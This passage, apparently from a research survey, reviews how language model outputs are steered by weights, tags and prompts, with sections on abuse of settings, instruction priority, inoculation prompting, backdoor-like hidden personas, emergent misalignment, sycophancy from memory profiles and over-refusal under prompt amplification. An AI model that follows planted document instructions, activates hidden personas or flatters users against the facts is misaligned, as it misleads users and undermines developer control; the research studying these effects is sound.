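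But both pairs include helpfulness. A policy that has learned to write less thorough answers as the weight on helpfulness falls would already move along the new front, especially since the humour classifier favours short, casual replies. The experiment shows transfer to one new objective alongside a familiar one, a weaker result than transfer to an entirely new pair. A useful control would replace "humour" with a meaningless word. If the results still spread out, the policy was mostly responding to the number next to "helpful".

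### Qualities that move together

A setting can also change qualities that the user didn't mention, partly because these qualities go together in the training data. Tsoi and Dönmez counted how often human ratings in HelpSteer favoured the same answer on two qualities, leaving out ties. The more helpful answer was also more correct in 97% of pairs, more complex in 80% and wordier in 77%.

Training for helpfulness can lengthen answers even if nobody asks for length. Wang and colleagues, who introduced Directional Preference Alignment, cite an experiment in which answers grew to 2.5 times their original length over repeated rounds of DPO. When Tsoi and Dönmez trained policies for helpfulness and brevity together, none of the weights in their main setup improved both. A separate setting for length makes sense because helpfulness and brevity trade off against each other.

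*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured side effects in ordinary models that had no special training on settings. The models rewrote news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and film or television synopses. Formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request named three of these qualities to change, using "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and left the fourth alone. The benchmark has 64 texts with 32 requests each, or 2,048 requests in all. Rare combinations of changes, such as more formal but shorter, are as likely to appear as common ones.

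Chang and colleagues treat the scores as coordinates and split each error into two parts. *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. The side-effect measure is the movement at right angles to that direction, divided by the total movement. Suppose a user asks to raise reading difficulty by 0.4, and the rewrite raises it by 0.3 but also raises formality by 0.4. The change in difficulty is 0.1 too small, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The total movement is 0.5, so the side-effect measure is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

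Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved with size. Even the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median of 0.718, which means a text changes about as much in ways that weren't requested as in the way that was. The overall error, the distance between the requested and actual scores, was 0.429 for GPT-4.1 and 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.770 for scores chosen at random.

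Many of the side effects followed familiar associations. For example, when asked for text that was harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to change in the same direction, and 0.535 when the user wanted opposite directions. The formulas allow a text to be both hard to read and informal, so such a request can be met.

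More detailed prompts improved calibration on Llama 3.1 8B but left large side effects. Generating four rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target reduced the model's error to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's error with a single attempt. Llama can therefore write texts that fit the request, but seldom does so on the first attempt. Further improvement takes much more computation, because each additional doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031.

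Reinforcement learning worked better on a simpler version of the task, which involved only difficulty and formality and asked the model to change one of them. The mean error of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.300 to 0.119, while picking the best of 128 attempts from the untrained model gave 0.210. Side effects did not fall (0.147 before, 0.160 after), but this comparison unfairly favors the untrained model, which copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases and so had no side effects in those cases.

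Chang and colleagues also asked the trained model to change both qualities at once, which its training had not included. Before training, side effects were larger when the two changes went in opposite directions (0.330) than when they went in the same direction (0.216). After training, the figures were almost equal, at 0.317 and 0.322. They interpret this as more independent control, but the gap narrowed mostly because side effects increased for same-direction changes, which had been the easier requests.

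Style instructions have side effects in newer models too. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 13 common style words collected from 125 research papers, such as "friendly", "expert" and "caring". Each model answered messages with and without an instruction to adopt one style, keeping the answers about the same length. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judged which answer showed more of each of the 13 styles.

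If an instruction had no effect on a style that the prompt didn't mention, answers written with it would win 50% of these comparisons. The actual results for such styles differed from 50% by 16.6 points on average. Some of these side effects are harmless or even welcome, since one would expect a caring answer to be empathetic, but others are less welcome. In everyday conversations, asking for "friendly" made answers less professional, and this was the most unexpected side effect in six of the eight models. Even in Llama 3.1 8B, where a different side effect was the most unexpected, the friendly answer seemed more professional than the neutral one in only 37.6% of comparisons.

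Cho and colleagues tried to undo these effects with extra instructions, activation editing, SFT and DPO. All four often moved the side effect in the intended direction but commonly weakened the style the user asked for. The same words and content often produce both the style and the side effect, so removing what makes an answer less professional can also remove what makes it friendly.

### Following degrees

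Ordinary models are better at adding a quality than at adding a particular amount of it. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark with three levels of detail. A broad instruction might be to convey autonomy, a narrower one to express it through the speaker's own choices, and the narrowest to use the word "self-authored". GPT-4.1 mini gave each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for following the style instruction, answering the question and fluency.

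With a plain instruction in the prompt, Gemma 2 9B scored 3.10 on the combined scale, against 0.81 with no instruction. Its score stayed near 3 at all three levels of specificity. The best method that edited activations scored 2.94 on broad instructions but only 1.72 on the narrowest. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that prompts can specify details, but every instruction in the benchmark requests a quality without specifying how much of it there should be.

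*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested words of degree directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to give architects "slightly" more time for innovation, "drastically" more, or one of eight degrees in between, by entering a share of working time into a tool. The ten words gave only five different typical shares. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, "moderately" to 45%, and "drastically" and "dramatically" to 70%.

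The starting share often mattered more than the word. When the prompt gave a current share of 0% or 5%, strong words led to shares about 40 points higher than weak ones. At 75%, all ten words led to a share of 80%. Some convergence makes sense because a high share has less room to increase, but a user couldn't tell from the wording how large a change to expect. Tabach ranked the words without testing how people use them, and studied one small model on one kind of task.

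In the same experiment, the model followed exact numbers perfectly. Numbers can be less precise for style, because no tool defines a formality of 5 out of 7 the way one defines 60%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, put settings such as "formality: 2/7" in front of 100 writing requests for Qwen3 8B. GPT-5 mini then rated how strongly each quality came through, also from 1 to 7. Raising the requested number by one raised the rating by 0.32 on average; perfect control would raise it by 1. Moving the setting from one end to the other changed the rating by about two points out of a possible six. GPT-5 mini agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

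Training a model on measured values instead of named levels can widen the range of its output. *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features* (2025) compares these two ways of controlling difficulty for language learners. Models trained to follow named levels from the European CEFR scale produced six distinct levels, from 0.211 to 0.685 on the paper's index. A model trained on numerical features of the text covered 0.073 to 0.883.

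### Amplifying a system prompt

If a prompt moves the answer in the right direction but not far enough, a developer can exaggerate its effect as the model writes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, do this by running the model under two system prompts. One describes the wanted behaviour and the other is a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". For each candidate token, the method computes

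z_target + α · (z_target − z_default),

where z_target and z_default are the token's logits under the two prompts and α is the strength. At α = 0 the model follows the target prompt as usual. Higher values favour tokens that the target prompt makes more likely and penalise those that it makes less likely.

Suppose the system prompt is an instruction to answer like a six-year-old, and the user asks for the melting point of iron. The model's next token could be the start of an exact temperature or of the phrase "really hot".

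| | Exact figure | "Really hot" | Chance of exact figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit under the default prompt | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| Logit under the target prompt (α = 0) | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| α = 1 | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| α = 2 | −1 | 4 | 0.7% |

The target prompt had already lowered the chance of an exact figure, but not enough to change the usual answer. The calculation resembles multi-objective decoding, except that it combines two prompts instead of two trained models and gives one of them a negative weight.

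Dong and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The gains were largest where the instruction went against the model's training as an assistant. When told to imitate a student who is bad at maths, Qwen 2.5 14B still got 91% of problems right at α = 0, but 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. When the same model imitated writers of different ages, its average error fell from 3.4 school grades to 1.8 at α = 2, a direct improvement in adherence.

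Gains on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions about format and length, were smaller. At α = 1, the share of instructions followed rose by 8.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.1 to 2.5 points for the other four models. At α = 2, those four did worse than with no amplification. Strong amplification also harmed abilities that the prompt was meant to preserve. With a prompt to imitate a good student, Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 75.5% at α = 2.

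Another test told a model to answer questions in one field, such as medicine, and refuse everything else. The results for Llama 3.1 8B depend heavily on the second prompt:

| Second prompt | α | Answers on-topic questions | Refuses off-topic questions | Refuses disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Default assistant | 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
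| Default assistant | 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| Explicit opposite | 1 | 98.2% | 44.1% | 3.1% |
| Explicit opposite | 3 | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

Acceptance of on-topic questions fell in all five models when the second prompt was the default assistant, although Dong and colleagues write that it remains stable. Much of the improvement therefore came from refusing more questions of every kind. Acceptance remained stable when the second prompt described the unwanted behaviour, an overly helpful assistant that answers every question whatever its role. That version was more selective but did little against questions designed to trick the model.

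Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to single phrases. Their tool compares the model's predictions with and without a phrase such as "funny", and a slider controls how much of the difference to add. One step on their test scale changed the judged intensity by 0.61, nearly twice the effect of writing the number in the prompt. The test used strengths from −10 to 10, but the finished slider runs only from 0 to 3, so a step on the slider may have less effect. In a study where 12 people tried to reproduce target texts, those using the tool met 3.6 of 4 preferences on average, compared with 3.3 for those using ordinary prompts.

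The same strength α can be too weak for one instruction and too strong for another, so it does not work as a target score. Dong and colleagues recommend starting between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only if the model still ignores the prompt. The method about doubles the computation per token, and it requires access to the model's logits, so a user who can only type into a chat window can't apply it.

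## Who should choose the setting, the user or the model?

A model that follows its setting perfectly is useful only if the setting is right. During training, reward models or annotators supply the numbers in the prompt. When the model is in use, a person has to supply them, and it's hard to predict what "helpful 0.8, harmless 0.2" will produce. Even MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, requires percentages.

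*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a setting can surprise a user. Someone asked whether touring musicians are usually unfaithful. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the model said it didn't have enough evidence. With all the weight on helpfulness, it agreed and mentioned an unnamed study in which musicians were twice as likely to have affairs. A user who turns up "helpfulness" probably doesn't expect a worse answer like this one.

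Several groups have therefore tried to let the model infer the setting from the request.

### Self-Guided Alignment

*Self-Guided Alignment* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second output, called a head, to the language model. This head predicts a score between 0 and 1 for each objective from the request. The system adds the scores to the prompt after the words "Your response must satisfy the following scores", and the ordinary head generates the answer. The prediction adds only 13 to 54 milliseconds per request.

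Both heads train together on requests x, answers y and recorded scores s. The combined loss is

L = L_answer + λ · ‖s − ŝ(x)‖².

L_answer is the usual SFT loss for writing y given x and s, or the DPO loss in a second version of the method. The other term is the squared error of the predicted scores ŝ(x). Wang and colleagues set λ to 1,000, partly because L_answer adds up over hundreds of tokens while each request has only one set of scores to predict.

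Six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained, and reward models compared their answers with reference answers. The table gives average win rates in percent. The two middle columns are averages across the six models.

| Method | HH-RLHF, helpful | HH-RLHF, harmless | HH-RLHF, overall | UltraFeedback, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 38.9 | 57.3 | 48.1 | 32.4 |
| CPO | 49.5 | 52.4 | 50.9 | 33.0 |
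| MODPO | 69.5 | 42.2 | 55.9 | 42.2 |
| Self-Guided Alignment, SFT | 55.8 | 49.3 | 52.6 | 38.1 |
| Self-Guided Alignment, DPO | 80.0 | 36.9 | 58.4 | 52.2 |

The DPO version has the best overall score on both datasets, but on HH-RLHF it is the most helpful method and the least harmless. The overall score counts the two objectives equally, which is a choice of weights. If someone gives harmlessness more than about two thirds of the weight, all three older methods score higher.

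The comparison with CPO is also uneven, because Wang and colleagues used only CPO's SFT stage and left out the DPO stage, which trains the model to avoid missing its targets. The SFT version of Self-Guided Alignment is the fairer comparison, and it leads CPO by 1.7 points on HH-RLHF and 5.1 on UltraFeedback.

### What the predictor learns

The predictor's training target is the score of a recorded answer. Suppose the data contains many requests to explain how vaccines work, and half of the recorded answers score 0.25 for verbosity while half score 0.75. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.5. A nurse who wants two sentences and a student who wants two pages can type the same request, and both will get 0.5. The predictor can only learn what is typical for a kind of request, unless the request itself indicates what the user wants.

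Sometimes the request shows what the user wants. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who asks for a joke about people resigning probably cares little about factual correctness. But the scores rate answers, so they reflect preferences only indirectly. In the largest errors on HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings on five qualities, the predictor's scores were far higher than the recorded ones. In one case it predicted 0.91 for helpfulness and the recorded score was 0. Wang and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect the user's preference, and note that the predictor tends to default to high scores when a request gives little information. That seems sensible, since the recorded answer was simply bad and the user is unlikely to have wanted an answer with no helpfulness.

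The method adds another bias when a request has several recorded answers, because it learns from the one with the highest average across all its scores. In HelpSteer2 these scores include complexity and verbosity, so an answer can be selected partly for being long.

An ablation compared predicted scores with other settings in the SFT version. These are the win rates for Llama 3.2 3B:

| Scores in the prompt | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 |
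|---|---|---|---|
| Low on everything (0.2 or 0.25) | 53.6 | 33.6 | 47.1 |
| 0.5 on everything | 53.8 | 32.7 | 49.2 |
| 1.0 on everything | 54.2 | 32.1 | 54.8 |
| Scores of the recorded answer | 54.1 | 34.8 | 53.8 |
| Predicted from the request | 54.5 | 34.1 | 58.3 |

On HelpSteer2, predicting the scores beats asking for top marks on everything by 3.5 points, and by 4.8 on Qwen3 4B. This is the best evidence that tailoring the scores to the request helps. On HH-RLHF, the setting hardly changes the overall win rate, so prediction can't explain much of the method's lead there. Wang and colleagues argue that people choose scores badly, but they didn't test scores chosen by a person.

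A user can still type scores by hand. But Wang and colleagues admit that training both heads together "may perturb the derived Pareto frontier", which means it may change the trade-offs available to someone who steers manually. They present the method as a separate direction, not a replacement for manual control. The ablation doesn't show how much manual control remains, because it raises or lowers all the scores together and never trades one objective for another.

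### Inferring weights

*Preference Orchestrator* predicts preference weights instead of scores, using a separate small network that reads the request. To create training targets, the method takes the answer that human raters preferred, scores it with every reward model, and converts the scores into weights:

wₖ = exp(rₖ / τ) / (exp(r₁ / τ) + … + exp(rₙ / τ)).

The constant τ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the highest score dominates. The reasoning is that people preferred the answer because it struck the right balance, so its scores should reflect that balance.

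The weighting formula can give the most weight to a quality that didn't affect the raters' choice. Suppose someone asks for help with a spreadsheet. The preferred answer scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, and the rejected one scores 0.3 and 0.9. The raters can only have been responding to helpfulness, since the answers are equally harmless. Yet the formula gives harmlessness 88% of the weight, because almost any answer about spreadsheets is harmless. Comparing the preferred answer with the rejected one would give a better estimate of what mattered to the raters.

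The method still did well in one test, which used the inferred weights to set the reward for each request while training Qwen2.5 7B on UltraFeedback. The resulting model won 63.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while a model trained with equal weights throughout won 44.2%. But the equal-weights model was a weak baseline, since supervised fine-tuning alone scored 48.5% and ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward model scored 55.3%. GPT-4o judged all the answers, so the test measures general quality, not whether people with different priorities each got what they wanted.

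In the version that puts weights in the prompt, the network recommends weights during training, but users can still set their own. At equal weights on HH-RLHF, this version scored 0.57 for harmlessness and 2.10 for helpfulness, compared with 0.34 and 2.00 for Rewards-in-Context. The researchers set those test weights by hand, so the gain comes from training on more suitable weights. It is little evidence of how well the network would choose weights for users.

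The paper also offers a theorem in favour of inferred weights. It gives a lower bound on the loss from using one fixed set of weights for every request. The corresponding bound for inferred weights shrinks to zero as training data grows. But a lower bound of zero doesn't mean that the actual loss is zero, or even smaller than the loss from fixed weights. The theorem also assumes that each request has one correct set of weights, whoever sends it, which a defender of user choice would deny.

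Meta-Aligner, which shares three authors with *Preference Orchestrator*, trains the weight network and the policy together. The network produces weights for a request, the policy answers, and the policy trains on the highest-scoring 70% of answers. Training then moves the network towards weights that make those answers more probable and, less strongly, towards weights computed from the answers' reward scores. The weights enter the model just before its last layer, so the prompt stays unchanged.

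In tests on Qwen3 4B, again with weights set by hand, Meta-Aligner had the outermost front for helpfulness against harmlessness and for helpfulness against humour. In an ablation, Xu and colleagues took the training weights straight from reward scores, and the results were worse than with random weights. This is a further reason to doubt that how much each objective mattered can be inferred from an answer's scores, although the network in *Preference Orchestrator* learned from human-preferred answers and may have averaged out some of the errors.

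### Why people might want the choice

The main argument for letting the user choose the setting is that people who send the same request want different things. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked a favourite from four answers to each, three of them chosen to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The answers of 21 language models were far more alike, and in English they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

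One of the paper's examples is the message "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. A predictor can't infer from the message which kind the user wants, so one trained on typical answers will give everyone the typical answer.

People also object to inferences they can't see or change. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) had 14 people plan gifts, trips and meals with four chatbots. Three of the chatbots adjusted a single preference, such as budget versus luxury, by editing the model's activations. The researchers measured how well the answers matched the preferences people had stated beforehand.

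| How the user sets the preference | Correlation with stated preference | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 0.11 | 0 people |
| A slider | 0.46 | 6 |
| Choosing between pairs of answers beforehand | 0.59 | 3 |
| The system infers it from replies | 0.26 | 5 |

People who liked the slider wanted control, while those who liked inference enjoyed not having to think about the setting. Even so, several wanted to edit what the system had inferred, and one said seeing its guesses "felt judgy".

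The table supports both sides. Ordinary prompting did worst, as expected if people find preferences hard to put into words, but the slider did better than inference. With 14 people, the differences are uncertain, and the ratings for satisfaction and sense of control didn't differ significantly between the chatbots. The high figure for choosing between pairs is also hard to interpret, because the strength this procedure settled on barely correlated with what the answers expressed (0.04). One person ended up with a strong budget setting by mistake and kept asking for luxury options. Some of the match therefore probably came from users correcting the chatbot as they talked.

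### Suggestions, presets and comparisons

A system can also suggest a setting and let the user decide. Jung (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning*, showed 25 people mock-ups of a study assistant with several tones of voice. Eleven preferred a version that suggested a tone for them to confirm, eight preferred one that switched automatically, and six preferred to choose the tone themselves. The differences weren't statistically significant. Some people said manual changes "interrupted the flow" of studying, and some felt out of control when the tone changed automatically. The final prototype shows a card suggesting an empathetic mode, which the user can accept or dismiss with one tap, and a "Why?" button that explains the suggestion.

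Presets such as "concise" or "cautious" also make it easier to choose a setting. A developer can read hundreds of answers under each of five presets before release, but cannot do this for every combination of weights. Users then choose among descriptions that the developer has checked. A person whose preferences lie between two presets, or outside all of them, still has to describe those preferences in ordinary words.

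Users can choose between answers instead of stating numbers, and a few choices can narrow down a person's weights. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness. Suppose the user prefers an answer that is 0.5 points more helpful than its rival and 0.3 points less harmless. Then 0.5w must exceed 0.3(1 − w), so w is above 0.375. If the user next prefers an answer that is 0.3 points less helpful and 0.4 points more harmless, w must also be below about 0.57, which rules out most of the scale from 0 to 1.

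*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applied this procedure to the past choices of 80 raters, each of whom had made at most four comparisons. For 78 of them, a range of weights was consistent with all their choices. The other two had contradicted themselves. Consistency is easy with so few comparisons, so the result is better evidence that the procedure is practical than that the weights are accurate.

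The answers a user chooses from also have to differ in the values they reflect. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers from a model independently, an answer reflecting traditional values appeared in only 15% of sets on average. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Without that step, a user may never see the answer they want, however carefully they choose.

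### Settings learned from earlier conversations

A user's history can supply what a single request leaves out, but not reliably. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 US students, about 90 queries each. From these chats, GPT 4.1 Mini inferred political views that 71% of the students judged at least somewhat accurate. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 45%. A system that silently acted on such guesses would often be wrong, so users need a way to see and correct them.

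An accurate guess can also do harm, because a model with information about its user may agree with them too readily. Jain and colleagues found that, for requests for personal advice, adding a memory profile (a summary of the information the system had gathered about the user) increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. The newer GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

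Agreement isn't always a fault, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted only cases where the model agreed when it should have corrected or questioned the user. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the request raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, so part of the effect doesn't depend on knowing the user. A long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly.

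This suggests limiting what a user's history can change. A record that someone likes short answers and dislikes jargon can safely shape every reply, but a record of their beliefs shouldn't affect whether the model flags a claim as false. This limit is hard to enforce with a free-text profile because the whole profile is in the prompt for every answer. Separate settings for length, tone and level of detail would make it easier to enforce and give the user specific entries to correct.

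## Can the setting be abused or overridden?

A model that follows its setting will also follow a harmful one. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could put harmful target scores into the prompt, and they note that every conditional training method has this problem. The setting can also lose its effect because it shares the prompt with other text. A long conversation or a document written to manipulate the model can make the answer deviate from the setting.

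### Which objectives should be adjustable?

Training on target scores also teaches a model to write bad answers on request, so the developer has to decide which labels users can set. Dong and colleagues, who developed SteerLM, left out labels for hate speech, personal information and answers in the wrong language, because nobody should want more of these. They kept toxicity and violence, which a writer of game dialogue or a safety tester might need.

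If an attribute is left out of the training labels, users can't set it through the prompt, but the model can still show the behaviour. Dong and colleagues trained on every conversation in the Open Assistant collection, so any hateful answers stayed in the data without being labelled as hateful. A developer could instead train with the label and have the software always set it to 0, which steers the model away from those answers as long as nobody else can change the value.

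Dong and colleagues suggest letting users control only some attributes unless they can show an acceptable use for the others. Their own model was hard to abuse in this way, because even the highest toxicity setting made its answers only slightly more toxic. But that was a result of weak control rather than a safeguard, and a model that followed its tags more closely would also be easier to steer with a harmful tag.

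A developer can also limit the range of a setting, but training can still favour harmful answers when the weights are limited. Suppose the highest weight a user can put on helpfulness is 0.7, which leaves at least 0.3 for harmlessness. Suppose also that a harmful answer scores 0.9 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness and 0.9 points lower on harmlessness. At the highest helpfulness weight, its weighted total is 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.36 points higher, so training favours it. A developer can set the limit more directly with a minimum target score for harmlessness, but the model can miss the target. A firm limit requires safeguards outside the model, such as the extra checks and filters that Yang and colleagues recommend.

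### Who may write the setting?

With tags, ordinary software can enforce most of the rules. The user moves a slider, and the software checks that the value is allowed before writing the tag. The software should also remove anything in the user's message that resembles a tag, since the model may not be able to distinguish a tag the user typed from one the software wrote.

A setting written in ordinary words has no fixed format to check. One safeguard is to restrict who writes it, as Controllable Safety Alignment does by having the model's provider review each safety configuration. Another is to train the model to put the system prompt above the user, and the user above third-party text, such as a web page the model has opened. Castillo and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wallace and colleagues that trains models to respect this kind of priority.

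Suppose a developer uses the system prompt to require formal answers, and a user wants a summary of a document that contains an instruction to use slang. A model with the right priorities treats that instruction as part of the document and writes a formal summary. If the user asks for a short summary, the model should make it both short and formal, since the two requests don't conflict. The ranking therefore lets users adjust an answer within limits the developer sets.

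Ranking the system prompt above other instructions resolves conflicts between them, but it gives a harmful system prompt the same priority. The model also learns this ranking from training examples, so the ranking can fail on text that differs from them. The model receives every source as tokens in one sequence and has to infer from that sequence which instructions to follow.

### Learning from bad text behind a tag

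A developer worried about harmful settings might prefer to remove all harmful text from the training data. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, argue that this loses too much, because models also learn useful things from that text. They kept the text and labelled it, starting from the first stage of training.

The researchers split documents into sentences, or lines in the case of code, and scored each one automatically. They put a "good" marker before each segment that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trained the model on all of it with ordinary next-token prediction. To generate text, they started with the good marker. This applies the target-score idea, with only two scores, to 3.32 billion tokens of raw text instead of a set of chat answers.

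Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters to avoid toxic text, personal information and violations of a Python style guide. A classifier scored the toxicity of each sample from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with the markers. The model trained with the markers to avoid toxic text also did slightly better than the ordinary one on a reading comprehension test. For code, however, training with the markers did worse than ordinary training on a programming benchmark. Filtering out the bad documents was also competitive at producing clean output, but it caused the largest loss of general ability on two of the three tasks.

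Using the markers from the start of training reduced leaks of personal information. The final score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 when they appeared only in the second half, and 0.0023 when they appeared only in roughly the last tenth. Early markers also made the models harder to provoke. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would elicit bad text. After ten rounds, the model with markers throughout leaked about as much personal information as a model with late markers did after one. But its scores were still rising in the tenth round, so a persistent attacker could extract more.

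The models were tiny by current standards, and the same classifier labelled the training text and graded the results. Developers have since applied the idea to larger models. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 had good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of its training text. Castillo and colleagues describe a 2025 project by Maini and colleagues that combined harmfulness tags with filtering, rewriting and examples of refusals.

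The finished model still responds to the bad marker, so anyone who can insert it can ask for the bad text. The model might also write the marker itself partway through an answer. For toxicity and personal information, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports setting the probability of both markers to zero during generation. This stops the model from producing either marker, but the developer still has to keep them out of the user's text.

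### Inoculation prompting

Korbak and colleagues added the good marker when they used the model. Another option is to label only the bad behaviour during training and leave the label off when using the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) do this with ordinary sentences in *Inoculation Prompting*. They give the training data a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, train as usual, and remove the prompt afterwards.

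In the simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training example carried the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. Inoculating it against capitals, with a system prompt that described that habit instead, had the reverse effect.

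Tan and colleagues think it works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 0.1% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to. The training loss for a Spanish answer is the negative logarithm of its probability, so it is about 6.9 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. The instruction therefore leaves the model almost nothing to learn about Spanish, while the capitals are as surprising as before.

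Two further tests support this explanation. In one, a system prompt that resembled a working one but didn't mention the unwanted behaviour gave no protection. In the other, the researchers first taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, so the effect came from what the model had learned the prompt meant. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, for reasons that are unclear.

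The practical aim is to reduce *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on odd tastes in art and music, and all three caused emergent misalignment. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated it in each case. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

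### When the unwanted trait comes back

Inoculation can hide a trait without removing it. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could still bring out the bad behaviour fairly easily. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 against the effects of insecure code, but misaligned answers returned when they gave it harmless system prompts, including an instruction to seek the truth. The same prompts did not cause misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

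They also trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it a hidden Hitler persona, which appeared when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. Inoculation nearly eliminated this in most of the ten models they trained, as long as there was no system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, the figure was close to 100%, far higher than without inoculation. Prompts that shared a few words with the inoculation prompt could also bring the persona back, as could a prompt with the opposite instruction.

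The outcome depends heavily on wording. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona disappeared in every training run and returned only when the system prompt was very close to the original. Dubiński and colleagues therefore treat the two cases as examples of what can happen, not as estimates of how often it happens.

How the training answers are produced also matters. In another experiment, models learned to answer trivia questions with obvious lies. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's lies and 11.6% after training on its own. In the second case, harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. But training on its own answers didn't help Qwen3 32B in a similar test. For DeepSeek V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers lowered the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4%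 in the original version of the experiment. All these tests used supervised training, so they give only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

One possible repair is to use a label that no ordinary prompt resembles. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a new token and gave it a meaning before assistant training began. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents describing AI systems that misbehave in a special research mode, marked by the token, and behave well everywhere else. They later trained the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in this mode.

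The documents gave the token a useful meaning. Without the token in its prompt, the model gave risky advice in 21% of test answers, compared with 49% for a model with the same system prompts but without the documents. Other kinds of misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%. Harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over to some extent.

Even so, standard inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more than the new method did and preserved the harmless habits better. The new method didn't work reliably on models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to those used in training also raised misbehaviour when the token was absent. A meaningless token doesn't prevent this if the model also learns to associate the bad behaviour with the surrounding sentence.

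*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes weakening the link between the prompt and the model's behavior directly, by restoring the inoculation prompt and training the model to answer as it would have without it. This makes sense when the prompt is no longer needed. It doesn't suit a developer who wants an adjustable setting, because the method is designed to make the model ignore the setting.

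### Why other text can outweigh the setting

The leaks in inoculation come from a general feature of language models, which is that they infer what kind of text they are writing from everything before it. Castillo and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. If f is the source, the probability of the next token is

P(next | text) = Σ P(next | text, f) · P(f | text),

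where the sum runs over both sources. The second factor is the model's estimate of which source it is continuing, and whoever writes the text can change it.

Suppose a setting in the prompt makes the model 90% confident that the answer should be formal, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that each casual sentence that follows is three times as likely in casual text as in formal text. After two such sentences the odds are even, and after four they are 9 to 1 in favour of a casual answer. A long, friendly conversation could have this effect without anyone attacking the model.

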